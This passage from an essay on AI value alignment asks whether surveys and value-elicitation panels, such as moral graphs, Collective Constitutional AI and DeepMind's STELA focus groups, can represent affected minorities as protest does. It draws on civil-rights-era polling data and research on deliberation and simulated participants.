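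Edelman and colleagues argue that methods that record only preferences treat a society's rejection of slavery as an arbitrary shift, while a better representation would show it as a change that more general moral principles support. This describes abolition well in retrospect. Before the Civil War, though, slaveholders accepted many of the same general principles and disputed how they applied. Americans today would readily approve an arrow from a master's care to universal freedom. A panel of white Virginians in 1850 probably wouldn't have, so the arrow would have appeared only after most people had changed their minds.

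### After the first graph

In 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute planned a second graph with 100 scenarios instead of three and participants from around the world, and wanted to fine-tune ChatGPT on the result. It estimated that recruiting and interviewing people would cost $50,000. Klingefjord's *Wise AI*, a completed appeal on the funding site Manifund, raised $5,550 for a different project, generating synthetic data (text written by an AI system) and using it to fine-tune an openly available model. The institute's *Research Applications*, an undated list of projects, also describes a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" as funded and in progress.

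The Meaning Alignment Institute then released a small model, *WiseLLama-8B*. Its documentation warns that the model's understanding of values comes from synthetic data and may not match real-world ethical considerations. The model marks which values it considered in writing an answer, which makes it easier to inspect than most. But synthetic data takes the project further from the people whom norms affect. When a model supplies the values, a small group's representation depends entirely on how the training texts describe that group.

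Since then the Meaning Alignment Institute has written mainly about other things. In June 2025 it proposed AI agents that would bargain with companies on behalf of large groups of consumers, and in July it announced full-stack alignment, a programme to bring both institutions and AI systems into line with what people value. Shallow Review's *Aligning to context*, a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of about five full-time researchers work on this approach.

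*Full-Stack Alignment*, the programme's main paper, appeared in its current form in December 2025, with more than 30 authors. It still uses the trial with 500 Americans as its worked example of moral graph elicitation. It says that approaches of this type remain mostly theoretical, with few working examples, and lists as an open question whether they can capture the values of larger and more diverse populations. It also repeats the case against slogans, but concedes that while a phrase such as "Abolish the Police" may only signal which side someone is on, it may also be shorthand for a complex position on public safety and spending.

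In February 2026 Klingefjord turned to a different way of giving a model values, the 84-page constitution that Anthropic had written for its model Claude. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Model Integrity and Character* mostly praises the constitution for describing a coherent character instead of listing rules. Klingefjord thinks a model with a stable character will behave better in situations that nobody foresaw. But rules are easy to revise one at a time, and the essay asks, "How do you contest a character?" It proposes writing values down in a structured form, so that people can trace a mistake to the value behind it and correct that value. This would help someone who wanted to challenge a model's behaviour and had the standing to get it changed, but it leaves open who has that standing.

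*Full-Stack Alignment* gives moral graphs a much larger role than advising on homework. In one of its examples, a powerful company's AI system gets permits for a construction project so quickly that many people lose their homes before they can respond democratically. The paper suggests that AI representatives, guided by structured models of what the public values, could negotiate on those people's behalf without polling them each time. It asks for safeguards against manipulation and for justifications that anyone can audit.

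The company wants the land and the residents want to stay, which is very close to the kind of conflict the institute said in 2023 its process was unsuitable for. The residents might also be a tiny part of the population whose values the representative had learned. If the representative accepted a settlement that most people would consider wise, such as fair compensation and a new flat across town, the residents could read its reasons afterwards, but they might already have lost their homes.

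## Whether a survey can do what protest does

Residents in that position could also march on the building site, at the risk of losing a day's pay or getting arrested. If a well-designed survey could achieve as much as a march, they would be better off filling in a questionnaire. The American civil rights movement is a test case because pollsters interviewed people about the protests during the movement itself.

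### Polls from the years of the marches

In May 1961, Black and white activists known as Freedom Riders travelled together on buses through the South to test court rulings against segregated bus stations. Mobs beat many of them and burned one bus. On 28 May, Gallup began interviewing 1,502 adults around the country. The results are in *iPOLL Search Results*, a download from the Roper Center's archive of old polls. One question was, "Do you approve or disapprove of what the 'Freedom Riders' are doing?" Of those asked, 61% disapproved and 22% approved.

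Gallup put that question only to the two-thirds of people who could say something about who the riders were, so those who disapproved made up about 41% of the whole sample, short of a national majority. On another question, a majority of 57% said that sit-ins, "freedom buses" and other demonstrations would hurt Black people's chances of integration in the South, while 28% said they would help.

Later polls gave similar results, but interviews with Black Americans gave very different ones. The questions below are shortened, and the originals referred to "Negroes". NORC is the National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago.

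| Pollster and date | Who answered | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, June 1963 | 1,606 adults | Are mass demonstrations more likely to help or hurt the cause of racial equality? | 27% help, 60% hurt |
| Gallup, August 1963 | The 71% of 1,588 adults who had heard of the planned March on Washington | What are your feelings about it? | 23% favourable, 60% unfavourable |
| Gallup, May 1964 | 1,640 adults | Are mass demonstrations more likely to help or hurt the cause of racial equality? | 16% help, 74% hurt |
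| NORC, April 1963 | Black respondents, 11% of a sample of 1,515 | Would you take part in a peaceful march or picket for equal rights here? | 72% yes, 28% no |
| Harris, February 1965 | About 1,250 Black adults | How would you rate Martin Luther King's work for Black people's rights? | 94% positive, 3% negative |
| Gallup for *Newsweek*, May 1969 | 977 Black adults | Are marches, picketing and demonstrations helping or hurting the cause? | 74% helping, 10% hurting |

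The Los Angeles Times' *March on Washington* (2013) gives slightly different figures for the march, 63% unfavourable and 22% favourable, but the difference is too small to matter here.

The national samples included Black people, but too few to change the totals much. In a Gallup poll of May 1963, according to BET, 92% of Black and 35% of white Americans had a favourable view of King. The overall figure was 41%, which implies that Black people made up about a tenth of the total:

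0.105 × 92 + 0.895 × 35 ≈ 41.

Their near-unanimity raised King's rating by six points.

Someone who judged progress by national polls would have concluded in June 1963 that the demonstrations were a mistake, and in May 1964 that they were a worse one. President Johnson signed the Civil Rights Act just over a month after the May poll. From Black respondents' answers alone, the same person would have concluded that the people segregation harmed wanted equal rights badly enough to march for them, or at least said they did. In April 1963, that conclusion would have rested on about 165 interviews.

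But answering "help or hurt" requires a forecast. A committed integrationist might have answered "hurt" because she expected white voters to react badly, so these answers don't show how many people thought segregation was just. People's opinions of a protest could differ a good deal from their opinions of its aims. The Harris Poll (1964) reported general opposition to the student movement in the summer when students went to Mississippi to organise Black voters. Yet it concluded that Americans would support the president if he had to enforce court orders to desegregate.

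The polls of 1965 are harder to interpret. That March, state troopers attacked voting-rights marchers in Selma, Alabama, in front of television cameras. In May, Harris found 48% siding with the civil rights groups and 21% with the state of Alabama. Pew Research Center's *50 years ago mixed views about civil rights* (2015) adds that 76% supported a voting rights law in April. But it also cites a poll on the 1964 Civil Rights Act in which 68% wanted the government to enforce it moderately and only 19% wanted vigorous enforcement. An observer could have concluded that most Americans now accepted civil rights in principle but were in no hurry to enforce them, which was roughly Condorcet's position on abolishing slavery.

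In August 1966, Harris asked white people to imagine being in the same position as Black people and say whether marching would then be justified, and 54% said it would not. Three years earlier, 72% of Black respondents had told NORC that they would join a march.

Black respondents did not approve of every protest, though. In January 1965, Harris asked them about boycotts in which parents kept their children out of school to protest against segregation. Only 19% thought these were generally a good idea, while 64% thought they were a bad one. Organisers who claimed that Black people as a whole supported the tactic would have been wrong.

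### What a count leaves out

In a 1948 paper, reprinted in *Symbolic Interactionism* (1969), the sociologist Herbert Blumer argued that pollsters were measuring the wrong thing because they treated society as a collection of separate individuals whose opinions all had the same weight. He thought public opinion forms mainly through groups such as unions, farmers' organisations and trade associations, whose leaders take positions, argue with one another and put pressure on decision-makers.

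A senator therefore wants to know who holds an opinion, how well organised they are, and whether they are going to get "vociferous, militant, and troublesome". He can't learn any of this from a percentage, or even whether a given answer came from an archbishop or an itinerant labourer. Blumer thought that pollsters predicted elections well because an election counts separate people with one vote each, and that this success did not show that polls could measure other kinds of opinion.

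Blumer was describing how opinion takes effect, and an archbishop's opinion has more effect than a labourer's. In Mississippi in 1960, planters were well organised and had the attention of their senators. An accurate account of effective opinion there would have reproduced the bias that Anderson wants to correct, and counting planters and farmhands equally would have been an improvement. But Blumer was right that a percentage conceals people's positions in society. The 60% and 27% of June 1963 didn't show which respondents had to live under segregation. Blumer accepted that a general referendum might serve as "a corrective supplement and not as a substitute" for opinion that people with a stake in the issue organise themselves.

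The political scientist Benjamin Ginsberg went further and argued that polling changes public opinion as well as misdescribing it. A chapter from his 1986 book *The Captive Public*, which appeared in French as *Les sondages et la transformation de l'opinion publique* (2001), sets out four changes:

- The pollster pays the cost of expressing an opinion, which people otherwise pay themselves. Indifferent people's views then appear alongside those of the committed. As Ginsberg remarks, one rarely hears of a march on Washington by people who think everyone should worry less about abortion.
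- Officials can find out about discontent while it is still an attitude, before anyone acts on it.
- Groups lose their hold over what counts as their members' opinion. In 1947, union leaders fought the Taft-Hartley Act, which restricted unions, but polls showed that their members cared much less about it. Several members of Congress from strongly unionised areas then felt safe voting for it.
- People respond to a prompt, where they once chose for themselves when to speak and what about.

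Ginsberg thinks that polling, on the whole, makes public opinion easier for governments to live with. Richard Nixon's administration answered protesters by citing polls of a "silent majority". Ginsberg accepts that most Americans had little sympathy for the protesters, but he points out that many people stayed silent because they had no firm opinion. An AI developer could use a value-elicitation panel in much the same way. If a disability group complained about how a model spoke to its members, the company could reply that a representative panel had approved of the model's values.

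He overstates his case about the federal commission on the urban riots of the 1960s. He says it used surveys to find attitudes among Black people that the government could try to change, and did not call for changes to the institutions they were angry about. But its March 1968 report blamed white racism for conditions in the ghettos and called for large programmes in employment, education and housing. Officials who commission a survey to prevent unrest can still learn from it that the unrest has a just cause.

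The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu asked whether respondents held the opinions they reported, a question Blumer had not raised. In a 1972 lecture, published as *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (1973), he challenged three assumptions behind every poll: that everyone can produce an opinion, that all opinions are worth the same, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. A pollster may make people answer a question they have never thought about, and then report the answers as opinions they already held.

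According to Bourdieu, this is why polls work well in quiet times and fail in a crisis. When a strike or a revolt breaks out, people have to choose between groups that have already taken positions, and they may make a choice they would never have mentioned to an interviewer. He describes an experiment in which ten people judged two pieces of metal to be the same length. The researchers then privately told nine of them to say the lengths differed. When the researchers asked all ten again, the tenth person changed his answer too.

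Bourdieu uses this to show that people form opinions in company. But the tenth person was right the first time, before anyone had put pressure on him. The privacy that makes a confidential interview artificial can also make it valuable, because it lets someone disagree with the neighbours without their finding out.

### Who marches and who answers

Sidney Verba, another political scientist, defended surveys on grounds of equality. He and two colleagues had found that people with more resources are heard more through activities such as campaigning and contacting officials. In a passage quoted in Berinsky's *The Two Faces of Public Opinion* (1999), Verba says that surveys come closest to representing the public without bias, because taking part "requires no resources". Surveys also don't rely on people to select themselves, as activism does, because researchers choose whom to interview.

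A national survey of Black Americans supports him. In *Protest*, the sociologist Gary Marx (1966) classified respondents as militant if they were impatient for civil rights, supported demonstrations and saw discrimination as a serious barrier. About 3% of those with no formal schooling were militant, compared with 70% of those with some postgraduate training. Only about one in ten older Southern women from farms showed strong concern with civil rights, compared with nearly half of younger Northern men from big cities. If militants were also the most likely to protest, someone who learned about segregation only from protesters would have heard too little from the people least able to escape it.

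Interviewers did reach some of those people. One, a domestic worker, said that most Black people were "so lazy they don't deserve equal rights". She may have absorbed her employers' views, or guessed what the interviewer wanted to hear. A simple count would give her answer the same weight as that of someone who had spent years working out why Black people were poor. Surveys can therefore make up for activism's bias towards the educated, but some of the answers they add will reflect adaptive preferences.

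Equality also depends on what researchers do about people who don't answer. In an example from Bourdieu, 20% of people say yes to a question on the French government, 50% say no and 30% don't reply. A newspaper that leaves out the last group can report 29% for and 71% against. In French surveys, women were less likely than men to answer political questions, and less educated people were less likely to answer questions that required knowledge. On moral questions, such as whether to punish children, he found that social classes differed little in how often they answered. This is encouraging for panels on values, although he adds that some people may treat a question as political when others treat it as moral.

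Adam Berinsky, a political scientist, found that a different group was giving the "don't know" answers. A national election survey in 1992 asked whether the federal government should see to it that Black and white children went to the same schools. Interviewers first asked whether people had been concerned enough about the question to favour one side, and 35.3% gave no opinion. Those who gave one were split almost evenly.

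Berinsky tested whether some people who didn't answer were hiding their opposition to integration because it might make them look racist. He modelled whether people answered together with what they answered, and adjusted for differences such as age, education and political knowledge. The remaining influences that made people more willing to answer also tended to make them more likely to support integration, so those who didn't answer were probably more opposed than those who did. The same method predicted the result of New York's 1989 mayoral election, in which one candidate was Black, better than the raw pre-election poll figures did.

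His correction could make a large difference. If three-quarters of the people who gave no opinion were opponents, real support would be 41% rather than 49%. Out of 1,000 people, the supporters would be about 320 of the 647 who answered and 88 of the 353 who did not.

This error makes moral progress look greater than it was. People hid their views because a norm had already changed, so the survey overstated how far their convictions had changed with it. Tam distinguishes between what people believe and what they think their group expects. By 1992 it had become embarrassing to oppose integration, which was a real change in social norms, but many people apparently still opposed it and had only stopped saying so.

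### Protest and the pollster's list of questions

Survey researchers can ask only about issues they have noticed, and protest has often brought those issues to their attention. Bourdieu found fewer than twenty questions about education in the files of French research institutes for 1960 to 1963, and more than two hundred for a period of less than four years after the student revolt of May 1968. Even then, the institutes often asked whether politics belonged in secondary schools but rarely whether teaching methods should change.

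Something similar happened in the United States. Louis Harris carried out the first large national studies of Black Americans' attitudes in 1963 and 1965, for *Newsweek*. Gary Marx used data from a research programme on antisemitism that had planned to interview fewer Black people. According to the archive's description, *Negro Political Attitudes, 1964* (2007), the researchers expanded that part of the sample because of the riots in the summer of 1964. They added separate samples from Chicago, New York, Atlanta and Birmingham.

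Activists told in 1960 to wait for a good survey of Black opinion would have been waiting for something their own protests helped bring about. But surveys don't always depend on protest. NORC asked about segregated streetcars in 1942, well before the sit-ins, and researchers today can recruit extra members of a small group without a riot to prompt them. They do have to know that the group exists and what to ask it, and no questionnaire could have used the term "sexual harassment" before Carmita Wood's supporters coined it.

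### How much of the work a survey can take over

Surveys can partly do what protest does in informing people of harms they did not see. Angus Campbell and Howard Schuman interviewed more than 5,000 Black and white residents of 15 cities in early 1968 for the National Advisory Commission on Civil Disorders (1968). About a third of the Black respondents believed they had faced discrimination at work. Two-fifths thought that many Black people missed out on good jobs because of discrimination, compared with a fifth of white respondents. These figures show how common the experience was and how far white people underestimated it, which a march could not have measured.

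A questionnaire is much worse at uncovering harms that nobody has described yet. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, John Zaller admits that his book on mass opinion understated the force of opinions that people may be unable to put into words when an interviewer prompts them. Open-ended interviews, like those behind the moral graph, should do better than multiple-choice questions, but each person still has to explain the trouble alone, and nobody has to read the results.

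Surveys can provide much of the evidence that people do not accept a rule, and sometimes more than protest can. Silence is hard to interpret, as it was after the Massachusetts referendum of 1895. In the *Newsweek* poll of 1969, only 11% of Black respondents said that they or a family member had taken part in a sit-in. Yet 70% of the sample thought that sit-ins, boycotts and similar activities had helped Black people win their rights, and 14% thought they had hurt. Staying out of the sit-ins was therefore poor evidence that someone opposed them.

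A survey can do what protest does only if respondents are safe. Ginsberg reports a story that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, studied surveys of German attitudes to the Nazi regime and asked for the names of people who had given the wrong answers. Researchers also have to report the affected group's answers separately, and they can't always rely on people to say whether a rule affects them. Ginsberg notes in *The Perils of Polling* that the American estate tax affected only about the richest 2%, but 77% of respondents in one poll thought it affected everybody. Researchers would need to know people's circumstances, such as how much property they expected to leave.

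Surveys are a poor substitute for protest as evidence of how much an issue matters to people, because protest requires sacrifice, while anyone can choose the highest number on a scale. In 1969, 41% of Black respondents said they would join a sit-in if asked, nearly four times the proportion who had joined one or had a relative who had. Some had no doubt lacked an opportunity, but the difference is a reason not to assume that people would do what they say they would. A researcher could force respondents to make trade-offs by giving each person a fixed number of points to divide among several issues. That would show which issue mattered most to each person, but not whether it mattered more to her than to someone else.

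Both sides can also feel strongly. Matthews and Prothro (1962), in *Southern Racial Attitudes*, described the differences between Black and white Southerners as extreme and "intensely felt". Surveys could establish this, and the violence against the Freedom Riders also suggested it, but neither could show whose feelings were better justified.

People cannot show by answering a questionnaire that they have a capacity others say they lack. Researchers can report what people have done elsewhere, and this is sometimes enough to refute a prejudice. Gary Marx found that militant Black respondents were better informed than others, belonged to more organisations and felt less hostility towards whites, contrary to a common view of activists as embittered misfits. But they had acquired those abilities and habits outside the interview, which required them only to reply. Participants in the Montgomery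 bus boycott, by contrast, used such abilities in public.

A survey can even put the denied capacity up for debate. Campbell and Schuman asked white respondents whether Black people had worse jobs, education and housing mainly because of discrimination or because of "something about Negroes themselves". Many blamed Black people, most often citing a supposed lack of ambition. It was useful to know how common this prejudice was, but Delany might have recognised the way white people gave opinions about what was wrong with Black people as if that were an open question.

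Finally, contention can make the powerful answer to those they harm. A survey can do this only if somebody has promised beforehand to act on it. According to Ginsberg, the Polish government learned from surveys in the 1950s that many young people were still religious, which it had not expected of a socialist generation. It responded with a campaign of antireligious instruction. The young people had told the government the truth, but it treated their answers as a problem to manage and had no obligation to reply to them.

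Democratic governments can use polls in a similar way. Dick Morris, President Clinton's pollster, wrote that "you don't use a poll to reshape a program" but to find better arguments for it. In Darwall's example, the man standing on your foot could survey everyone in the room, including you, and learn that you want him to move. But he could ignore the results and stay where he was, so you would still have to tell him to get off.

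### Finding a change that protest has already made

A defender of surveys could accept all this and still say that surveys have a different purpose, which is to measure whether protest has changed a norm. On this view, a survey panel doesn't need to correct the biases of the powerful, because contention has already done so before anyone recruits the panel.

Surveys are good at measuring how public opinion changes. In figures compiled by Smith and Sheatsley, support for integrated public transport and for equal job opportunities rose from less than 45% in the early 1940s to well over 70%. King's favourable rating fell to 33% in 1966 but had reached 94% by 2011, according to BET. Pew Research Center (2023) found that 81% of adults thought he had a positive effect on the country and 3% a negative one. Without such series, people would have to estimate these changes from memory, and those who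 had changed their minds might not remember thinking differently.

Figures like these don't show that protest caused the change. Between 1942 and 2011, millions of people left the South, more people finished school, and almost everyone who had been an adult in 1942 died. Researchers can narrow down the possible causes by asking the same question frequently, because they can then see whether opinion moved after a particular event. Someone who already knew that the people harmed by segregation had challenged it could then treat lasting approval as part of the evidence for progress.

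Surveys can be more useful when the people harmed by the old norm are living under the new one. In 1968, Campbell and Schuman asked Black city residents whether they preferred separate or integrated arrangements in schools, shops, friendships and other areas. More than three-quarters preferred integration even on the questions where separation was most popular, and many cited racial harmony and equal treatment as well as better facilities. 42% also thought that Black children should study an African language, an idea that Campbell and Schuman say few people had considered several years earlier. The movement's supporters still wanted the integration it had asked for, but many also wanted something that a panel designed around its original demands might have missed.

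The main problem with waiting for the change is that an AI developer has to choose a model's values now, while some norms are still in dispute. A panel recruited in June 1963 would have told the developer that demonstrations hurt the cause of equality. A model trained on that answer might have advised a student in North Carolina, and everyone else who asked, not to sit at a segregated lunch counter. By the time a later panel approved of the sit-ins, the model would already have discouraged some of the people whose protests helped change the panel members' minds.

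## Panels built around affected groups, and ways to challenge their results

A developer choosing a model's values in June 1963 could have asked many more Black Southerners about segregated lunch counters. It could also have let them talk among themselves first, write some of the questions, or see the result and object to it. Researchers have tried most of these, but rarely for AI or in combination.

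### Whom AI developers have asked

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a small research organisation, ran the exercise described in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region, but not race, because the survey company's tools didn't track it. They admitted only people who said they had recently talked about generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because pilots without this filter had attracted spam. The filter probably excluded many people who don't follow AI but are affected by it, such as job applicants whose CVs a model sorts.

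Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. Moderators cut the list to 275. Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups based on how they had voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other group that did. They turned the top-scoring statements into principles and trained a model on them.

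*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this a kind of rule by the majority. The formula is stricter than an ordinary majority vote, though. The cut-off came out at 0.723, which takes about 85% agreement in both groups, so a large faction can block a statement. A small group can do so only if its members vote so differently from everyone else that the software treats them as a group of their own. Suppose a statement endorses a norm that harms ten of the participants, or 1%. All ten vote against it and everyone else votes for it. If the ten belong to one of two groups of 501, the score is

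1 × 491/501 ≈ 0.98.

The highest score in the real exercise was 0.96. Participants also voted, on average, on only 34 statements each, about an eighth of the final list, so perhaps one or two of the ten would have seen this statement.

General panels sometimes consider minorities' needs. This one asked for a model that is accessible and flexible for people with disabilities, a principle missing from Anthropic's own list. The resulting model showed less bias than the comparison model on all nine social dimensions tested, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The researchers had not matched the sample on disability, so it is hard to tell whether disabled people proposed the idea. The demand was also easy to agree to, since it required nothing of the other participants.

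OpenAI's 2025 survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide covered more countries, but a group that makes up 1% of the world's population would still have had only about ten members in it, spread across those countries. Anthropic came closer to identifying affected groups in December 2025, when an AI interviewer questioned 1,250 professionals about using AI at work. Anthropic reported separately on the 125 people in creative occupations and the 125 scientists among them. It used the interviews to study how people work with AI, not to set rules for a model.

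### More affected people in the sample

Oversampling means recruiting more members of a small group than its share of the population would call for, which makes the group's own figures much more reliable. One person's answer moves the group's result by 20 percentage points if the panel includes five members of the group, but by only one point if it includes 100.

Oversampling gives the group little extra influence on the overall result. Researchers usually weight the answers afterwards so that each group counts in proportion to its size, which means the 100 members again count for 1% of the total. Even without weighting, if 100 of 500 panel members came from the group, they would make up about three of every 15 judges on an arrow in a moral graph, and the other 12 could outvote them.

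Adding members may also make little difference if the questions are very general. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked Americans to choose the five most important of 12 values for AI systems, and then to rate some of the values in scenarios such as a bank using AI to screen loan applicants. After dropping inattentive respondents, they had 516 people from a representative sample, 607 online crowdworkers and 140 AI practitioners.

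Women and Black respondents rated most of the values as more important than other people did. But people who reported having experienced discrimination did not rate fairness higher. They were more likely to put fairness ahead of privacy, but not ahead of how well the system performed. Liberal political views predicted concern for fairness better than experience of discrimination did.

This result doesn't rule out that victims of discrimination have something particular to say about it. The analysis held race, gender and politics constant, which may have hidden part of the effect. The survey also described a fair system as one that treats all people equally, which few people would object to. Someone who knows exactly how a bank's questions catch out applicants like her can't convey it by choosing "very important" on a five-point scale. A recruiter who wants her knowledge would need to ask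 what happened to her, because a ticked box marked "discrimination" would reveal little.

Jakesch and colleagues also estimated how much the underrepresentation of some groups among practitioners affected the ratings. Black people made up 2.2% of the practitioners and 15% of the representative sample, and women made up 40% and 52%. These gaps accounted for only about 15% of the practitioners' tendency to rate the values as less important, so hiring a more representative workforce would not by itself have brought the practitioners' ratings into line with the public's.

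### Outnumbered in a discussion

Unlike survey respondents, panel members can learn from one another by discussing a question. But people in a small minority may not be heard much. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, tested this with 470 people in 94 groups of five. They randomly varied the number of women in each group and whether it decided by majority or had to be unanimous. Each group discussed how to share out money that its members were about to earn, and chose a principle that could also apply to society. The discussions lasted 25 minutes on average and had no moderator.

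If everyone had talked equally, each person would have had 20% of the conversation.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each woman | Majority rule: each man | Unanimity: each woman | Unanimity: each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

A lone woman talked much less than the men when a majority could decide without her, but nearly as much when the decision had to be unanimous. Under majority rule, women caught up only when there were four of them. Unanimity also strengthened lone men, who talked far more than the women in their groups. The more a person talked, the more likely the others were to name them the most influential member.

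The same conditions changed what women said. In *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert counted references to children, families, the poor and the needy. Women tend to raise these subjects more than men when pollsters ask about the country's problems. Under majority rule, women used such terms 6.3 times per thousand words when they were outnumbered and 15 times when they were in the majority. When women were outnumbered, a woman was the first to raise one of these subjects in 6% of the groups that decided by majority and 31% of those that had to be unanimous.

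Under majority rule, groups with more women than men also set a guaranteed minimum income $3,580 higher than groups where women were outnumbered. When women were outnumbered, raising these subjects seemed to backfire. The more they talked about them relative to taxes and salaries, the less generous the group was, although this result comes from only 25 groups. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, found that outnumbered women under majority rule also faced more hostile than supportive interruptions, and then lost influence in their own eyes and in other people's.

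Because the researchers assigned people at random, the different decisions can't be explained by who chose which group. The same woman might have argued for poor families in one group and kept quiet in another. This is a serious problem for treating a panel's verdict as evidence, because the verdict depends partly on how people were grouped.

All the participants were white, and the women in the study were not there as victims of any norm, so the figures may not apply to a disabled person on a panel of able-bodied people. Better-run discussions may also be more equal. Alice Siu, of Stanford University's Center for Deliberative Democracy, finds no evidence that inequality is inevitable in forums designed to prevent it. Much of this research concerns Deliberative Polls, in which people discuss an issue and then fill in questionnaires privately. Abdullah, Karpowitz and Raphael (2016), in *Affinity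 Groups, Enclave Deliberation, and Equity*, reply that such polls don't require the group to decide anything together, and that researchers seldom ask less privileged participants whether they felt they had an equal say.

If a panel has only one or two affected people, its organiser could give them more influence by requiring unanimity. But this would also give every other member a veto, so a planter on a panel about slavery could have held up abolition indefinitely.

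### Talking separately first

Affected people could also meet on their own before they join the others. In the income experiment, all-women groups set the most generous minimums, averaging well above $30,000. Abdullah and colleagues recommend separate meetings as one stage in a process that also includes mixed discussion. They think people are more willing to attend these meetings, gain practice in arguing, and don't have to act as the sole representative of their group.

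They give the example of a 2006 forum in Silicon Valley on whether local governments should provide broadband. The organisers had invited only people from groups with the least internet access, including poor, elderly and disabled residents. A blind participant described having his identity stolen, others turned out to have similar fears, and online privacy became one of the group's main concerns. The organisers had left it out of the briefing papers, even though one of them regularly taught the subject at a university. In a mixed group, the blind man might have told his story to people who had antivirus software and no reason to pursue the issue.

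Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond (2009) studied this forum more closely in *Deliberative democracy and inequality*. The twelve participants met over three weekends, read briefing papers, questioned experts and wrote ten pages of recommendations. After the first weekend, most of them saw no important disagreements within the group, but after the last weekend all twelve could name at least one. Ten of them later said the process had made them rethink their initial views. This is some evidence that the group didn't just talk itself into a single opinion. Outside experts who answered a survey also thought the participants were well informed, though most of the experts invited to take the survey didn't respond.

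Twelve people are too few to show that separate meetings usually go so well. Psychological research gives reason for caution, because members of like-minded groups sometimes push one another towards more extreme views. Abdullah and colleagues therefore want organisers to group people by their position in society rather than by their existing views. The distinction matters when interpreting experiments such as the one in *Talking with like-minded people*, where Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund put 207 people into like-minded or mixed groups according to their views on immigration. A group of recent immigrants, by contrast, might disagree sharply about how many more people to let in.

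Separate meetings don't solve the problem of who gets invited. Táíwò's warning about elites applies to these meetings too, since the people in an affected group who answer advertisements and have free weekends may be its better-off members. The group also still has to defend its conclusions in the mixed session, where its members may again be outnumbered.

### Rules drawn from marginalised groups

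In *STELA*, a Google DeepMind project, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) applied separate discussion to AI. They held eight online focus groups with 44 Americans, two each for women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Participants read conversations between a user and a chatbot, rated how appropriate the replies were, and discussed them for 90 minutes. The researchers deliberately chose borderline cases. In one, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot replies that after five years as a software engineer the user is no longer "underprivileged".

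In each community's first session, a moderator asked what was missing from the examples, and the researchers added the participants' suggestions to the material for the second session. This gave participants some control over the questions, which people on most value-elicitation panels don't have. Their control was limited because the researchers had already decided that the study would be about offensive or harmful replies.

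The researchers turned the participants' objections into 38 rules and compared them with rules that developers had published for three other models, including Claude. Some of the participants' rules were very specific. Latino participants wanted chatbots to avoid the term "illegal aliens", and African American participants objected to inferences about race from skin colour. One chatbot explained that Black people are underrepresented in technology because fewer of them have computers and internet access. A participant called this partly correct, but said it left out the poorer services that states provide to Black schools.

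Participants also cared a great deal about impartiality, which accounted for about a fifth of the entries when the researchers sorted the rules by theme, and for none of those in the Claude rules. Bergman and colleagues suggest that people whose experiences are often dismissed may especially want a chatbot to be fair. That is plausible, but the general sample in *Collective Constitutional AI* also emphasised impartiality more than Anthropic's principles did, so the preference may distinguish the public from developers more than it distinguishes marginalised people from everyone else. A control group of white men discussing the same conversations would have helped settle this. The specific rules are better evidence that the focus groups found something a general panel would miss.

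The researchers wrote the rules from their notes on the discussions, and participants did not have to agree on the rules. Experts on each community checked whether the wording was faithful. A further review revealed some tensions between what participants wanted and legal and human rights standards, but the published rules don't include changes from that review. The researchers did not train a model on the rules, so nobody knows whether a chatbot that followed them would treat these groups better.

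A panel organiser could go further and let affected people choose the topic. If the women who met over Carmita Wood's case had been worried about software that their employers used to monitor them, they would probably not have chosen to rate a chatbot's politeness. The risk is that a developer gets answers to questions it didn't ask and can't act on, at least not by changing a model.

### A separate verdict

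A panel can report affected people's answers separately from everyone else's, as the pollsters who interviewed Black Americans in the 1960s did. This takes little extra work if the panel has already oversampled them. Separate results keep the majority's answers from hiding a minority's refusal, and show the developer where to look for a problem.

It doesn't tell the developer what to do when the two verdicts differ. One option is to use the scoring formula from *Collective Constitutional AI* but define the groups by people's position under a norm instead of letting software infer them from votes. In the earlier example, the ten harmed participants would then form their own group. None of them agreed with the statement, so it would score

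0 × 1 = 0,

where the original method gave it 0.98.

That amounts to a veto, and how reasonable it is depends on how the groups are defined. Someone would have to decide that people who need a wheelchair ramp get a veto and that shopkeepers who must pay for the ramp do not. Defining the groups by power, such as who can leave or who can change the norm, makes this decision less arbitrary, but it won't always single out one group. If two affected groups want opposite things, every proposal on the subject would score close to zero, and the developer would still have to choose what the model does.

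### Simulated participants

Recruiting people from small groups is slow and expensive, which tempts researchers to have a language model play them instead. A researcher can ask a model to answer as a 60-year-old blind man and get a thousand answers within minutes.

Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. The models tended to misportray groups, often giving answers closer to what outsiders imagine the group thinks than to what its members say. Their answers also varied less than those of real people. Both results make sense given how the models learn. Much of the writing about blindness, for example, is by sighted people, and most text doesn't say who wrote it. Training also favours likely answers over the unusual ones that members of any real group give.

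Newer models may imitate people better, and some techniques reduced the problem in the experiments without removing it. But even a better model would still be imitating what people have already written. A model could now invent a blind man worried about identity theft because such worries are well documented. It would have been much less likely to do so before anyone had described them, when a panel would have learned most from hearing about them. A simulated participant also has nothing at stake, so its agreement to a norm does not count as acceptance.

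Models can help prepare for a panel. In the STELA project, a single model generated both the user's and the chatbot's turns for the focus groups' material, but people judged the conversations.

### GPT-4o and the people it affected

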